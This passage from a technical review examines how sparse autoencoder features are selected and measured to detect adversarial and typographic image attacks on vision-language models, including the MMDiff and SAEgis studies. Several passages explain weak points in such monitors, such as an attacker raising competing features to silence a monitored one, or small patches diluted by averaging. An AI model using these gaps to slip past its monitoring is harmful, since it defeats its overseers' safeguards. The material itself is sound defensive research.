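The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which

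p_k ≤ (k / m) × q

where q is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will accept. All features up to that rank pass. With q at 5%, the 200th smallest of 16,384 p-values would have to be 0.0006 or less. If exactly 200 features passed, about ten of them at most would be false on average.

The standard form of this guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, but SAE features can depend on each other in more complicated ways. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adapts another method, knockoffs. It gives each feature a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with other features but no link to the label, and keeps the features that predict the label clearly better than their copies. The calculation is too large for a full SAE, so the study first keeps only the features with the highest average activation. This is a drawback for safety,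 because a feature for something rare, such as nerve agents, might be dropped before the test begins.

No correction removes a real but irrelevant difference. A feature for long prompts will pass the strictest test if the harmful prompts are longer.

A correction also doesn't help if researchers choose a feature and judge it on the same few examples. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) picked two features out of 16,384 for each class of sentence, and displayed their activity on the same 85 prompts used to pick them. One feature was active only on paradoxes, but on just 9% of them, which is a handful of prompts at most. The study rightly calls these features candidates rather than established detectors.

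### How MMDiff selects features

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed selection procedure for VLMs. The method, MMDiff, looks for features that changed when developers turned a language model into a VLM. Batra and colleagues applied it to three models and tested safety on PaliGemma 2, which is built on Gemma 2 2B.

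They started from public SAEs for the original language models and continued training them on the VLMs' activations, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. They compared three versions, trained to reconstruct all tokens, only image tokens, or only text tokens. The text-only version had the lowest reconstruction error and stayed closest to the original SAE, so they used it for everything that followed.

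"Text-only" means something different here than it did for Gemma Scope 2. The VLM did receive images during training, and the text tokens could take information from them through attention. The download page, OX-PIXL's *MMDiff*, confirms that the training loss leaves out the image positions. An operator should therefore use these SAEs on the text tokens after an image, not on the image tokens.

MMDiff then measures how far each feature's decoder direction has turned, using the cosine similarity between the direction in the original SAE and the direction after further training. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. MMDiff keeps the quarter of features with the lowest similarity.

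It also requires a minimum "visual energy", the average squared activation on inputs with images. Features that meet both conditions are called adapted features, and they made up about 20% of the total for PaliGemma 2.

A cutoff at the lowest quarter of similarity scores selects a quarter of the features, however little they have changed. For PaliGemma 2, the cutoff was a cosine similarity of 0.881, or a rotation of about 28 degrees. In a separate comparison of the two SAEs, Batra and colleagues classed 96.4% of all features as preserved, so most of the adapted features must have changed only moderately. Some of that change may come from the additional SAE training rather than from the VLM.

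Next, MMDiff measures each adapted feature's firing frequency, the share of tokens on which it is active, in a target set and in ordinary questions about images. It keeps a feature if the gap between the two frequencies is at least 0.05 and the odds ratio is at least 3. The odds ratio is the odds that the feature is active on a target token divided by the odds that it is active on an ordinary one. The table shows three invented features, with counts per 1,000 tokens.

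| Feature | Active on ordinary tokens | Active on unsafe tokens | Gap | Odds ratio | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "weapon" | 20 | 100 | 0.080 | 5.4 | Yes |
| "person" | 600 | 660 | 0.060 | 1.3 | No |
| "poison" | 1 | 10 | 0.009 | 10.1 | No |

A Fisher exact test then calculates how likely a difference this large would be if the feature were equally likely to be active on tokens from either set, and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction adjusts the p-values. The "person" feature would pass an uncorrected 1% test, so the odds ratio is also useful. But the Fisher test treats tokens in the same prompt as independent, which they are not, so the p-values exaggerate the evidence.

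The minimum gap also excludes some features that a monitor could use. For example, a feature that fired on exactly one token of every 30-token unsafe prompt, and never on ordinary prompts, would distinguish the two perfectly. MMDiff would discard it because its firing frequency on unsafe prompts would be only 0.033.

The last step is meant to remove features that respond to the wording of the questions. For each feature, Batra and colleagues took the five examples that activated it most and replaced the question with neutral prompts such as "Describe this image." The test was lenient, since a feature passed if it stayed active on at least one of the five neutral prompts. But a feature for a harmful combination of image and question, such as the shallow pond and the question about diving, should be inactive when the user asks only for a description. The filter would therefore remove it and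 keep features for harmful content in the image.

Much of the surviving features' activity still did not depend on the image. When the researchers replaced the image with a plain grey one and kept the text, the safety features' average activation fell by only 21.8%, even though the benchmark's text alone should not reveal the harm. Interaction scores, covered in a later section, test such dependence more directly.

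Batra and colleagues showed that their filters matter, at least for features about spatial relations such as "left of". They chose features by different rules, removed each set from PaliGemma 2, and measured the change in accuracy on spatial questions and on general questions about images.

| Selection rule | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Firing frequency only | −15.1 | −25.9 |
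| Firing frequency and neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| Firing frequency and adapted features | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All filters | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Selecting features by firing frequency alone turned up features that the model needed for nearly everything. Simpler searches often rely on comparing firing frequencies, so they may have the same problem.

### What the safety test found

The target set for safety was VLSBench, a benchmark of unsafe requests whose harmful intent is clear only with the image. MMDiff found 1,061 candidate features in PaliGemma 2. Batra and colleagues then removed each candidate's direction v from the activation y of every text token at every layer, replacing y with y − (y·v)v. For example, if y is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Another VLM judged whether each answer complied with the unsafe request.

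Removing a candidate lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 9.67 percentage points and accuracy on ordinary visual questions by an average of 0.03. Removing the top feature in each of the benchmark's six categories lowered ASR by 17.96 points (illegal activity) to 28.14 points (self-harm) and changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than one point. The 24% figure in the paper's abstract is the average for these six features, well over twice the average for all candidates.

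The six results are probably too favourable. The researchers used VLSBench's unsafe prompts both to select the features and to measure ASR, and they describe no held-out set. If they also picked the top features by their measured effect, luck would inflate the results further. Suppose each category had 177 candidates that all truly lowered ASR by 9.67 points, and measurement error had a standard deviation of 5 points. The best candidate in a category would then appear to lower ASR by about 23 points.

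The safety test also lacks a control with random features. Batra and colleagues ran this control in the spatial test, where removing ten random features lowered average accuracy by less than half a point, but they report none for VLSBench. The spatial result makes it less likely that removing an arbitrary direction would have a large effect, but it can't rule this out for safety, because the spatial test used yes-or-no questions and VLSBench requires longer answers, which are easier to disrupt.

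The researchers acknowledge that removing some of the safety candidates made the model produce garbled output instead of a refusal, and that they need an additional filter to exclude these cases. A garbled answer doesn't comply with an unsafe request, so it lowers ASR just as a refusal does. Their controls would probably miss milder damage. One consisted of yes-or-no questions, which a model may still answer correctly when its longer answers have deteriorated. The other counted unsafe answers to 100 safe prompts, and a model that writes nonsense would do well on it.

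Choosing features purely by how much their removal changes the model would still have these problems. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that features with large effects often just reconstruct one dominant component of the activations, and that these features differ between training runs.

### Why a lower attack success rate does not reveal a safety check

Even if every one of these reductions in ASR is real, they suggest that the features are not part of the model's safety processing. If a feature helped the model recognise harm and refuse, removing it should make the model refuse less often, and ASR should rise.

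A simpler explanation is that the feature carries content that the unsafe answer needs. If a user sends a photograph of a homemade weapon and asks "How do I put this together?", a model that has lost its representation of the weapon can't explain how to build it. It might describe a piece of pipe instead, and the judge would record a failed attack even though the model was no more cautious than before.

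The feature could also have been suppressing refusals, so that removing it made the model more careful. Researchers would need to count refusals separately from vague, mistaken and garbled answers to tell these explanations apart. They could also ask the model without the feature to describe the picture. If it no longer mentioned the weapon, loss of content would be the better explanation.

Templeton and colleagues found stronger evidence that a feature is part of a safety check. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine and used attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the choice between two possible next words. The feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse. The feature does push towards refusal here, but the evidence comes from a single text prompt.

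Attribution can also find important features that are not strongly active. In another of their examples, a factual question about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, the ten features whose removal most affected the answer included only three of the ten most active features but eight of the ten with the highest attribution. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows how an operator who monitors only the most active features could overlook the ones that most affect the answer.

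## How changes in activation under adversarial images are measured

After choosing which features to monitor, an operator measures how their activations change when someone tampers with an image. Each feature has a separate activation on each of the image's hundreds of tokens, and there are several ways to combine these into one number. That number can also change for reasons unrelated to the attack.

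### What each measure can hide

For a feature with activation a_t on image token t, and T image tokens in total, the simplest measures are

mean = Σ a_t / T

maximum = the largest a_t

firing share = (number of tokens with a_t > 0) / T

Suppose an image has 100 tokens, and a "weapon" feature has a value of 6 on the five tokens that cover a gun. The table adds three hypothetical alterations, each of which leaves one measure unchanged.

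| Activation of "weapon" | Mean | Maximum | Firing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image: 6 on five tokens | 0.30 | 6 | 5% |
| 0.3 on all 100 tokens | 0.30 | 0.3 | 100% |
| 6 on one token | 0.06 | 6 | 1% |
| 1.2 on the same five tokens | 0.06 | 1.2 | 5% |

The mean does not show that the feature no longer picks out the gun. The maximum does not show the loss of four of the five gun tokens, and the share of tokens firing does not show an 80% fall in strength. All three would stay the same if the activity moved from the gun to the sky. Comparing the two images token by token would reveal the move, as long as the alteration had not shifted the picture itself. SAEgis, the detector introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), combines two of these measures by multiplying the maximum by the logarithm of one plus the number of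 firing tokens.

Researchers can also compare whole sets of active features. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of text prompts, does this with three quantities, where A₀ is the set of features active on the original input and Aᵥ the set active on the altered one:

overlap = |A₀ ∩ Aᵥ| / |A₀ ∪ Aᵥ|

newly active share = |Aᵥ \ A₀| / |Aᵥ|

inactive share = |A₀ \ Aᵥ| / |A₀|

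The overlap, also called the Jaccard similarity, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. It is undefined if both sets are empty. If 64 features are active on each image and the attack replaces one of them, the overlap is 63/65, or 97%, even if the replaced feature is the one the operator is monitoring.

The overlap also doesn't measure how strongly features activate, and it depends on the threshold for counting a feature as active. A feature whose activation rises from 0.05 to 0.15 counts as newly active at a threshold of 0.1, but as active on both images at a threshold of 0.001.

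To judge whether a change is consistent across images, researchers can calculate a standardised paired difference:

d = average of D / standard deviation of D

where D is the feature's value on the altered image minus its value on the clean version of the same image. Suppose a feature has values of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four clean images, and 0.6, 2.4, 4.6 and 6.4 on the attacked versions. The average change is −0.5 and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.12, so d is −4.3. The unpaired version, Cohen's d, divides the same change by the spread between images, which is about 2.6, and comes out at −0.2.

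The paired figure is suited to testing whether the attack affects the feature. It is a poor guide to whether a monitor could detect the attack, because in use the operator has only the altered image, without the original for comparison. An alarm triggered by low values of this feature would have an AUROC of 0.625, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Changes in rare features are harder to measure. A "weapon" feature is zero on both the original and adversarial versions of most photographs, and these zeros pull the average change towards zero. Researchers can restrict the comparison to images on which the feature was originally active, but this creates a bias because random fluctuations can then turn the feature off but not on. Almost any alteration will therefore seem to reduce how often it fires.

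### Comparing an attack with harmless changes

A sound experiment uses clean and attacked versions of the same image, so that differences between photographs can't be mistaken for effects of the attack. It also needs a version with random noise of the same magnitude as the attack.

Suppose a feature averages 0.8 on clean images, 0.2 on adversarial versions and 0.5 on noisy versions. The attack lowers it by 0.6, but noise alone lowers it by 0.3, so half of the drop is not specific to the attack. The specific part is

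(0.2 − 0.8) − (0.5 − 0.8) = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3

The clean value cancels out. For this question, the comparison that matters is between the attack and the noise.

Many attacks let each pixel value change by at most a fixed amount ε, and they often push a large share of the pixels to that limit. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε obeys the same limit, but its root-mean-square size is only ε/√3, or about 0.58ε. Randomly adding or subtracting exactly ε is a closer match in size for an attack that changes pixel values by the full ε.

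Even noise that closely matches an attack's perturbation will usually move the model's activations less than the attack does, because the attacker chose the perturbation for its effect. A feature that responds to any large movement of the activations could therefore still look specific to attacks. To check, researchers could take a random vector equal in length to the shift the attack causes and add it to the clean activations.

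The experiment should also include harmless edits that ordinary users make, such as compressing, resizing or brightening a photograph. If heavy compression lowered the feature above to 0.3, an alarm set to go off below 0.35 would flag both the average attack and the average compressed photograph. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that harmless changes can have large effects in text, where adding irrelevant context to a prompt or putting it in a new format changed the set of active features more than small local edits did.

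Noise is a poor control for typographic attacks. For the mug with a note reading "banana", better controls are the same mug with a blank note and with a note reading "mug". If a feature's activation rises equally in all three cases, the feature probably responds to the paper. If it rises for both words but not for the blank note, the feature responds to writing, and an operator who used it to detect attacks would get false alarms from street signs. For an adversarial patch on a screen, a natural control is the same scene with the patch switched off, as in a robot experiment described in a later section.

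The text also has to be the same for the clean and adversarial images, including any text the model has written. If an attack changes the answer from "a cat" to "a bus", features at the answer tokens will change because the words are different. Researchers can avoid this by measuring at the image tokens or the last token of the prompt, or by giving the model the same answer in both cases.

As with selecting features, researchers should choose what to measure on one set of images and report the result on another. They should also report a confidence interval based on the number of images, not tokens. With 100 pairs of images, an average drop of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5. Counting 256 tokens per image as independent measurements would make the interval sixteen times narrower, at roughly 0.29 to 0.31, without any new evidence.

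### When TopK silences an unchanged feature

Even with good controls, a feature can fall to zero because another feature outranks it, as "mug" did in the earlier TopK example. The invented example below has three features and k = 2, and it shows each feature's pre-activation, which is the value the encoder computes before TopK keeps only the two largest.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
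| Clean image, pre-activation | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial image, pre-activation | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Clean image, after TopK | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Adversarial image, after TopK | 3.0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Feature B falls from 2.0 to zero, although its pre-activation is the same in both images. The only real change is the rise in feature C. The mean, maximum and firing share would all show a complete loss of feature B, and a noise control wouldn't reveal the error if the noise didn't change feature C.

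Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that this kind of loss is common in text models. They measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it, mainly in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Common features, active on at least half of all inputs, stayed active on more than 95% of paraphrases. Rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active much less often, and raising k from 32 to 128 lowered their average from 64.5% to 49.7%. The larger k also reduced reconstruction error, so an operator who chose an SAE for low error could get less reliable rare features, and many safety-relevant features are probably rare.

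Huang and colleagues traced the problem to the cutoff between the features that TopK keeps and those it discards. They defined a feature's active margin as its pre-activation minus the cutoff. Features with the smallest margins dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those with the largest. In one case, a feature ranked 128th out of 12,288, 0.022 above the cutoff, fell to 155th after the sentence was paraphrased.

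Some features dropped to zero without being displaced from the top k. When k is large, the cutoff is often negative, so a feature can stay among the top k and still be zero because its own value is no longer positive. The researchers counted these cases separately, and anyone studying adversarial images should do the same.

They also trained SAEs to keep features ranked above their nearest competitors on paraphrases. For rare features in GPT-2, this raised the share that stayed active by 12.3 percentage points on the texts used to choose the settings and by 8.8 points on new texts. The training made almost no difference in Gemma 2 9B.

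These experiments tested non-adversarial paraphrases and used no images. The problem could be worse for adversarial images, because an attacker who knows the SAE could deliberately raise the activations of features that compete with the one an operator monitors.

An operator can detect displacement by recording each feature's pre-activation and final value, along with the TopK cutoff. Monitoring with a fixed threshold instead of TopK, as in the GPT-4o work described earlier, removes competition between features. BatchTopK, a variant in which features compete across a whole batch of inputs during training, also uses a fixed threshold after training.

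TopK also gives every token the same number of active features, however difficult the token is (*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024), so that number is of little use as a sign of tampering. Some features may never become active at all. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in Evo 1, a model of DNA sequences, more than 70% of features never became active because stronger ones always outranked them, even after the activations were centred. A constant zero from such a feature is not evidence that its concept is absent.

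ReLU autoencoders avoid the competition, but *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that their values understate how strongly a feature is present, because of the shrinkage described earlier. If shrinkage takes 0.4 off each value, a true fall from 1.0 to 0.6 appears as a fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The absolute change is still correct, but the relative drop appears to be 67% instead of 40%.

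### Other explanations for a drop

Displacement is one of at least four possible explanations when the activation of a "weapon" feature falls. The model may also have failed to recognise the weapon or represented it with different features, or the SAE may be reconstructing the model's activations badly because the input is unusual. Researchers can often tell these explanations apart with a dense probe, a classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The table lists the usual signs of each explanation.

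| Explanation | Dense probe for weapons | Pre-activation of "weapon" | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon not recognised | Falls | Falls | The model no longer mentions the weapon |
| Concept moved to other features | Stays high | Falls | Related features become active |
| Another feature displaced it | Stays high | Unchanged | The TopK cutoff rises above it |
| Poor reconstruction | Stays high | May rise or fall | Reconstruction error rises |

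These signs are not conclusive, because the probe can fail on unusual images too. But without them, an operator can't tell whether the attack has changed what the model recognises or only how the SAE encodes it.

The features that represent a concept can change even when the model works normally. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes how a general feature can stop activating on inputs where a more specific one takes over its role. This happened in a small artificial example even when the SAE was trained with BatchTopK and no L1 penalty. Similarly, a "weapon" feature might stop activating when a "knife" feature becomes active, so an edit that made a knife easier to see could make the image appear less dangerous.

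Interference is another possible cause. Models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading along a concept's direction v_j as

reading_j = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i)

where a_j is the concept's own strength and the sum covers all the other concepts. If another concept's direction has an overlap of −0.3 with "weapon" and its strength rises from 0 to 4, the reading for "weapon" falls by 1.2 even though its own strength is unchanged. An SAE's encoder may learn to correct for some of this overlap, but an attack can produce combinations that never occurred in its training data.

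Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks on image classifiers exploit this overlap. An attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship". When the classifier represented ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. A safety-relevant feature could therefore change as a side effect of an attack aimed at something else. That change might still help detect the attack, but it would not mean that the model's estimate of the danger had changed.

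Poor reconstruction may matter less for pixel attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* reports a negligible difference in reconstruction error between clean and adversarial images in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. However, an average over all directions could hide a larger error in the direction of one feature.

### Testing CLIP's features on attacked images

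In an appendix, Stevinson and colleagues tested more directly whether SAEs trained on ordinary images are usable on attacked ones. They used a 12-layer CLIP image encoder and a public set of SAEs with 49,152 features per layer, and made 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked images. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.02. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The table gives the share of images that the model classified correctly.

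| Images | Without SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

The results for original images show that the SAEs at layers 2, 5 and 8 preserve nearly everything the classification needs. The results for attacked images matter more for monitoring. A reconstruction contains only the features and a constant, so if the model still makes the mistake when given the reconstruction, the features must carry enough of the attack to cause it. This happened for at least 98% of the attacked images at each of these layers.

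Layer 11 is less suitable for these measurements. Its SAE lost 14% of the correct answers on original images and restored 11% of those on attacked images. The researchers suggest that SAEs may filter out some of the adversarial noise. If so, the features don't capture part of the attack, and measurements at this layer would understate its effect.

Random noise caused only 2% of images to be misclassified, which shows that the attacks succeeded because of their direction, not just their size. But every attack in the set had succeeded, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a crafted perturbation from the effect of a wrong classification. Adding failed attacks would help, and an operator would want to detect those too.

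The researchers then compared original, attacked and noisy images layer by layer. They plotted the number of active features, the overlap between active sets and the average activation, with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.001, for both the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens. They call these comparisons preliminary starting points for further work, so the accuracy checks are the firmer result. Averaging the patches could also hide local attacks, because a change confined to one of this encoder's 49 patches shrinks by a factor of 49.

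Differences in the number of active features need particular care. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also compared these counts on clean and adversarial images, but according to its revision notes, a plotting error had exaggerated the difference.

### Uneven activity across an image

Averaging over image tokens hides differences between them. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on every layer of a CLIP encoder. Between 300 and 700 features were active on a typical patch token, compared with 20 to 50 on a token in GPT-2. Patches near the centre of the image had more active features than those at the edge, and this held up to the final layer. The CLS token had few active features in early layers and many more from around layers 6 and 7.

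These counts depend partly on how the researchers trained the SAEs. On the feed-forward output of CLIP's first layer, weakening the L1 penalty tenfold raised the average number of active features from 57 to 598. The contrast with GPT-2, whose SAEs came from a different project, may therefore reflect training settings as much as differences between images and text. The difference between the centre and the edge is more convincing because it comes from a single SAE.

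This unevenness affects how sensitive a measure is to different parts of the picture. If an attack adds 50 active features to a single patch, the count there rises by 17% if the patch had 300, but by only 7% if it was a central patch with 700. Averaged over 49 patches, either change adds about one feature per patch. A harmless crop that moves an object away from the centre could change the average more.

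Joseph and colleagues also found that a few patch tokens have unusually large activation vectors, which can dominate an average. Suppose a feature has a value of 50 on one such token and 1 on each of the other 48. The large token then contributes about half of the mean of 2.0. If its value halves, the mean falls by about 26%, even though the feature's values on the other tokens haven't changed. If the feature disappears from all 48 other tokens, the mean falls by about 49%.

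A better approach is to compare each token with the normal range for its position on clean images. For a token with activation a, the standardised value is

z = (a − clean average at that position) / (clean standard deviation at that position)

An operator could then use the largest z, or the share of tokens with z above some limit, without the centre or a few large tokens dominating the result. The CLS token should have its own calculation.

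A TopK autoencoder would hide the unevenness because it keeps the same number of features at the centre as at the edge. It would probably also leave more features close to the cutoff on busy central patches, where many features compete for the same number of places. Displacement could then be most common at the centre, where the main object usually is.

### Finding features for written words

Joseph and colleagues also used differences in activation to find features involved in typographic attacks. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, added misleading words to each one, and kept every feature in CLIP's last layer whose average activation rose by more than 1. They then added any feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected. This helps when concepts move between features, because it brings in related features that the comparison missed.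 The final set contained 495 of the 49,152 features.

To test the set, they fixed all 495 features at zero and measured CLIP's accuracy on three separate collections of typographic attacks. They compared the results with Defense-Prefix, an existing method that adds a learned token to CLIP's text input.

| Method | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66% | 63% | 54% |
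| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Features set to zero | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. The test gives stronger evidence than a difference in activation alone, because removing the features weakened the attacks, and did so on images that weren't used to choose the features. In a related experiment on photographs of celebrities, the researchers removed features for blond hair so that CLIP wouldn't rely on hair color when classifying gender. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, while removing random features left it almost unchanged.

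The selection rule would need more work before an operator could use it to choose features for an alarm, because a minimum rise of 1 favours features whose values are already large. The rule accepts a feature that rises from 20 to 21.5 on average, even if it varies so much between images that the increase is useless for detection, but rejects one that rises from 0 to 0.9 on every attacked image and is inactive on all others. Ranking by the standardised paired difference would favour the second feature, and its AUROC on new images would confirm that it is the better detector.

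The comparison also can't distinguish misleading words from harmless ones, because the control images had no added words. This matters little for the defence, since CLIP can classify most ImageNet photographs without reading, but it matters more for a VLM, which people often ask to read signs and documents. A monitor built from these 495 features might well flag any image that contains text.

Many features can also change without much effect on the output. Joseph and colleagues set each of 12,000 features at layer 11 to a very high value and checked whether CLIP's predictions shifted clearly towards a few concepts. Only 1,322 features produced such a shift. Some of the others may affect predictions only in combination, or may represent concepts missing from the test's 5,000-word vocabulary. But a large change in one of them under attack would not, by itself, be a reason to expect a different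 answer.

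## Detecting tampered images by counting active features

SAEgis detects tampered images by counting active features that are typical of such images, whether or not those features affect the model's answer. Its developers published it in May 2026 and say it is, to their knowledge, the first use of SAEs to detect adversarial attacks on VLMs.

### From activations to an alarm

SAEgis attaches an SAE to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a VLM with about three billion parameters. The SAE has 32,768 features, with 64 active on each image token. It can be trained without labeling any images as adversarial.

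Finding the features that respond to attacks does require examples. The researchers give feature k a score on each clean and each adversarial image x:

s_k(x) = p_k(x) × log(1 + n_k(x))

where p_k is the feature's highest activation on any image token, and n_k is the number of image tokens on which it is active. Strength counts for more than area. Doubling the peak doubles the score, while going from 10 active tokens to 20 raises it by only 27%. They then calculate

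d_k = (average s_k on adversarial images) − (average s_k on clean images)

and keep the 256 features with the largest differences, which is less than 1% of the total.

From then on, only the number of active features matters. For a new image with T image tokens, the detector calculates

c(x) = (1/T) × Σ (number of the 256 features active on token t)

where the sum runs over the image tokens. It raises an alarm if c(x) is above the 98th percentile of the counts on a separate set of clean images. About 2% of clean images should therefore set it off.

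The invented example below has three features and four image tokens, and the detector keeps two features instead of 256. Scores use the natural logarithm.

| Feature | Clean image | Score | Adversarial image | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.69 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3.22 | 2.53 |
| B | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 5.49 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 5.49 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

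The detector keeps features A and C and ignores B, even though B has the highest activation in both images. On the clean image, A is active on one token and C on none, so the count is 1/4 = 0.25. On the adversarial image, A is active on four tokens and C on one, so the count is 5/4 = 1.25. If 98% of clean images had counts below 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 would flag only the adversarial image.

In the real SAE, 64 features are active on each token, so an attack can only change which ones. If the 256 selected features were no more common than the rest, the average number of them active per token would be about 0.5.

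The count is averaged over tokens, so a patch that covered 5% of the image and activated ten extra selected features on each of its tokens would raise the count by only 0.5.

Reconstruction error was nearly the same for clean and adversarial images, so it would make a poor alarm, even though such an alarm would need no examples of attacks. The similarity in error fits the CLIP experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, in which the SAE's features captured much of the attack.

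### Familiar and unfamiliar images

The researchers tried the SAE at nine sites and combined three of them in their main detector: the first and eleventh blocks of the vision encoder, and the projector. They used three image datasets. NIPS17 comes from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, another shares its name with the LLaVA model, and the third contains medical images. The attacks were SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which all make small pixel changes across the whole image. Each test used 100 clean and 100 adversarial images.

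For comparison, they tested a dense detector, which uses the model's original activations instead of SAE features. They also tested PIP, which asks a VLM irrelevant questions about an image and classifies the resulting attention patterns, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far explain in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026). The main measure was the F1 score:

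F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives average F1 scores in percent. In the "new dataset" tests, the researchers set up the detector on medical images and tested it on one of the other collections, or the reverse. In the "new attack" tests, they set it up on SSA-CWA and tested it on the other two attacks.

| Detector | Same dataset and attack | New dataset | New attack |
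|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, projector only | 93.7 | 88.4 | 56.0 |
| SAE, three layers | 97.3 | 94.4 | 97.2 |
| Dense, one layer | 93.0 | 75.1 | 50.8 |
| Dense, three layers | 98.0 | 82.2 | 98.0 |
| PIP | 95.0 | 79.4 | 89.3 |

The SAE detector has an advantage over the dense detector only on new datasets, so an operator whose images resembled the set-up data would gain nothing from the SAE. In tests on such images, the three-layer dense detector caught 98.6% of the adversarial ones and the three-layer SAE detector caught 97.0%, with almost identical precision. The two were also close on new attacks.

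There, the dense detector still caught 99.9% of adversarial images, but its precision fell to 71.4%. The number of false alarms follows from precision and recall. For example, a detector that catches 92 of 100 adversarial images with a precision of 69.1% raises 92 / 0.691 ≈ 133 alarms, 41 of them on clean images. The next table gives the false alarms per 100 clean images, calculated the same way and averaged over the three attacks.

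| Set up on | Used on | SAE, projector only | SAE, three layers | Dense, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | Medical | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| LLaVA | Medical | 14 | 6 | 53 |
| Medical | NIPS17 | 3 | 15 | 58 |
| Medical | LLaVA | 7 | 9 | 72 |

Both three-layer detectors raised about 2 false alarms per 100 clean images on familiar data. On new datasets, the average rose to 8 for the SAE detector and 47 for the dense one. Many of the 256 selected projector features were the same in all three datasets, which may be why the SAE's counts carried over better.

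It's less clear that the SAE is better at telling adversarial images from clean ones. Its advantage might be mostly that its threshold transfers better to new datasets. If a new dataset raised the dense scores of all images by the same amount, the old threshold would produce many false alarms even though adversarial images still had the highest scores. A new threshold set on clean images from that dataset would fix the problem. Precision and recall at one threshold can't show whether this happened, but AUROC could.

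SAEgis needs few examples of attacks. In one experiment, the researchers set up the projector detector on medical images and tested it on NIPS17. With 800 clean images and only ten adversarial ones for choosing features, it reached an F1 of around 80%.

### Unfamiliar attacks

On new attacks, the detector that used only the projector failed mainly by missing adversarial images. Its average recall was 87% when the researchers set it up on the same attack they tested it on, but 41% when they set it up on SSA-CWA. The table shows recall on M-Attack after setup on SSA-CWA.

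| Detector | NIPS17 | LLaVA | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, first encoder block | 91% | 98% | 83% |
| SAE, projector only | 35% | 58% | 30% |
| SAE, three layers | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Dense, one layer | 4% | 35% | 88% |
| Dense, three layers | 100% | 100% | 88% |

A different threshold would not have fixed the projector detector on NIPS17, because the counts for adversarial and clean images overlapped heavily. Any threshold low enough to catch most attacks would also have flagged many clean images.

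The researchers suggest that attacks differ in how they shift the image's overall representation, which the projector carries, but leave similar traces in fine textures and edges. Early encoder layers could detect those traces whatever the attack. Consistent with this explanation, many of the features selected in the first encoder block were the same for all three attacks, while in deeper layers SSA-CWA shared fewer with the other two.

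M-Attack and FOA-Attack, however, selected nearly the same features in the first block, probably because they work in similar ways. The "new attack" results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method detects very different attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran a broader test on CLIP-style models, with a detector that doesn't use an SAE. They trained it on one standard pixel attack and tested it on four others, including one that warps the image instead of adding noise. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in every test.

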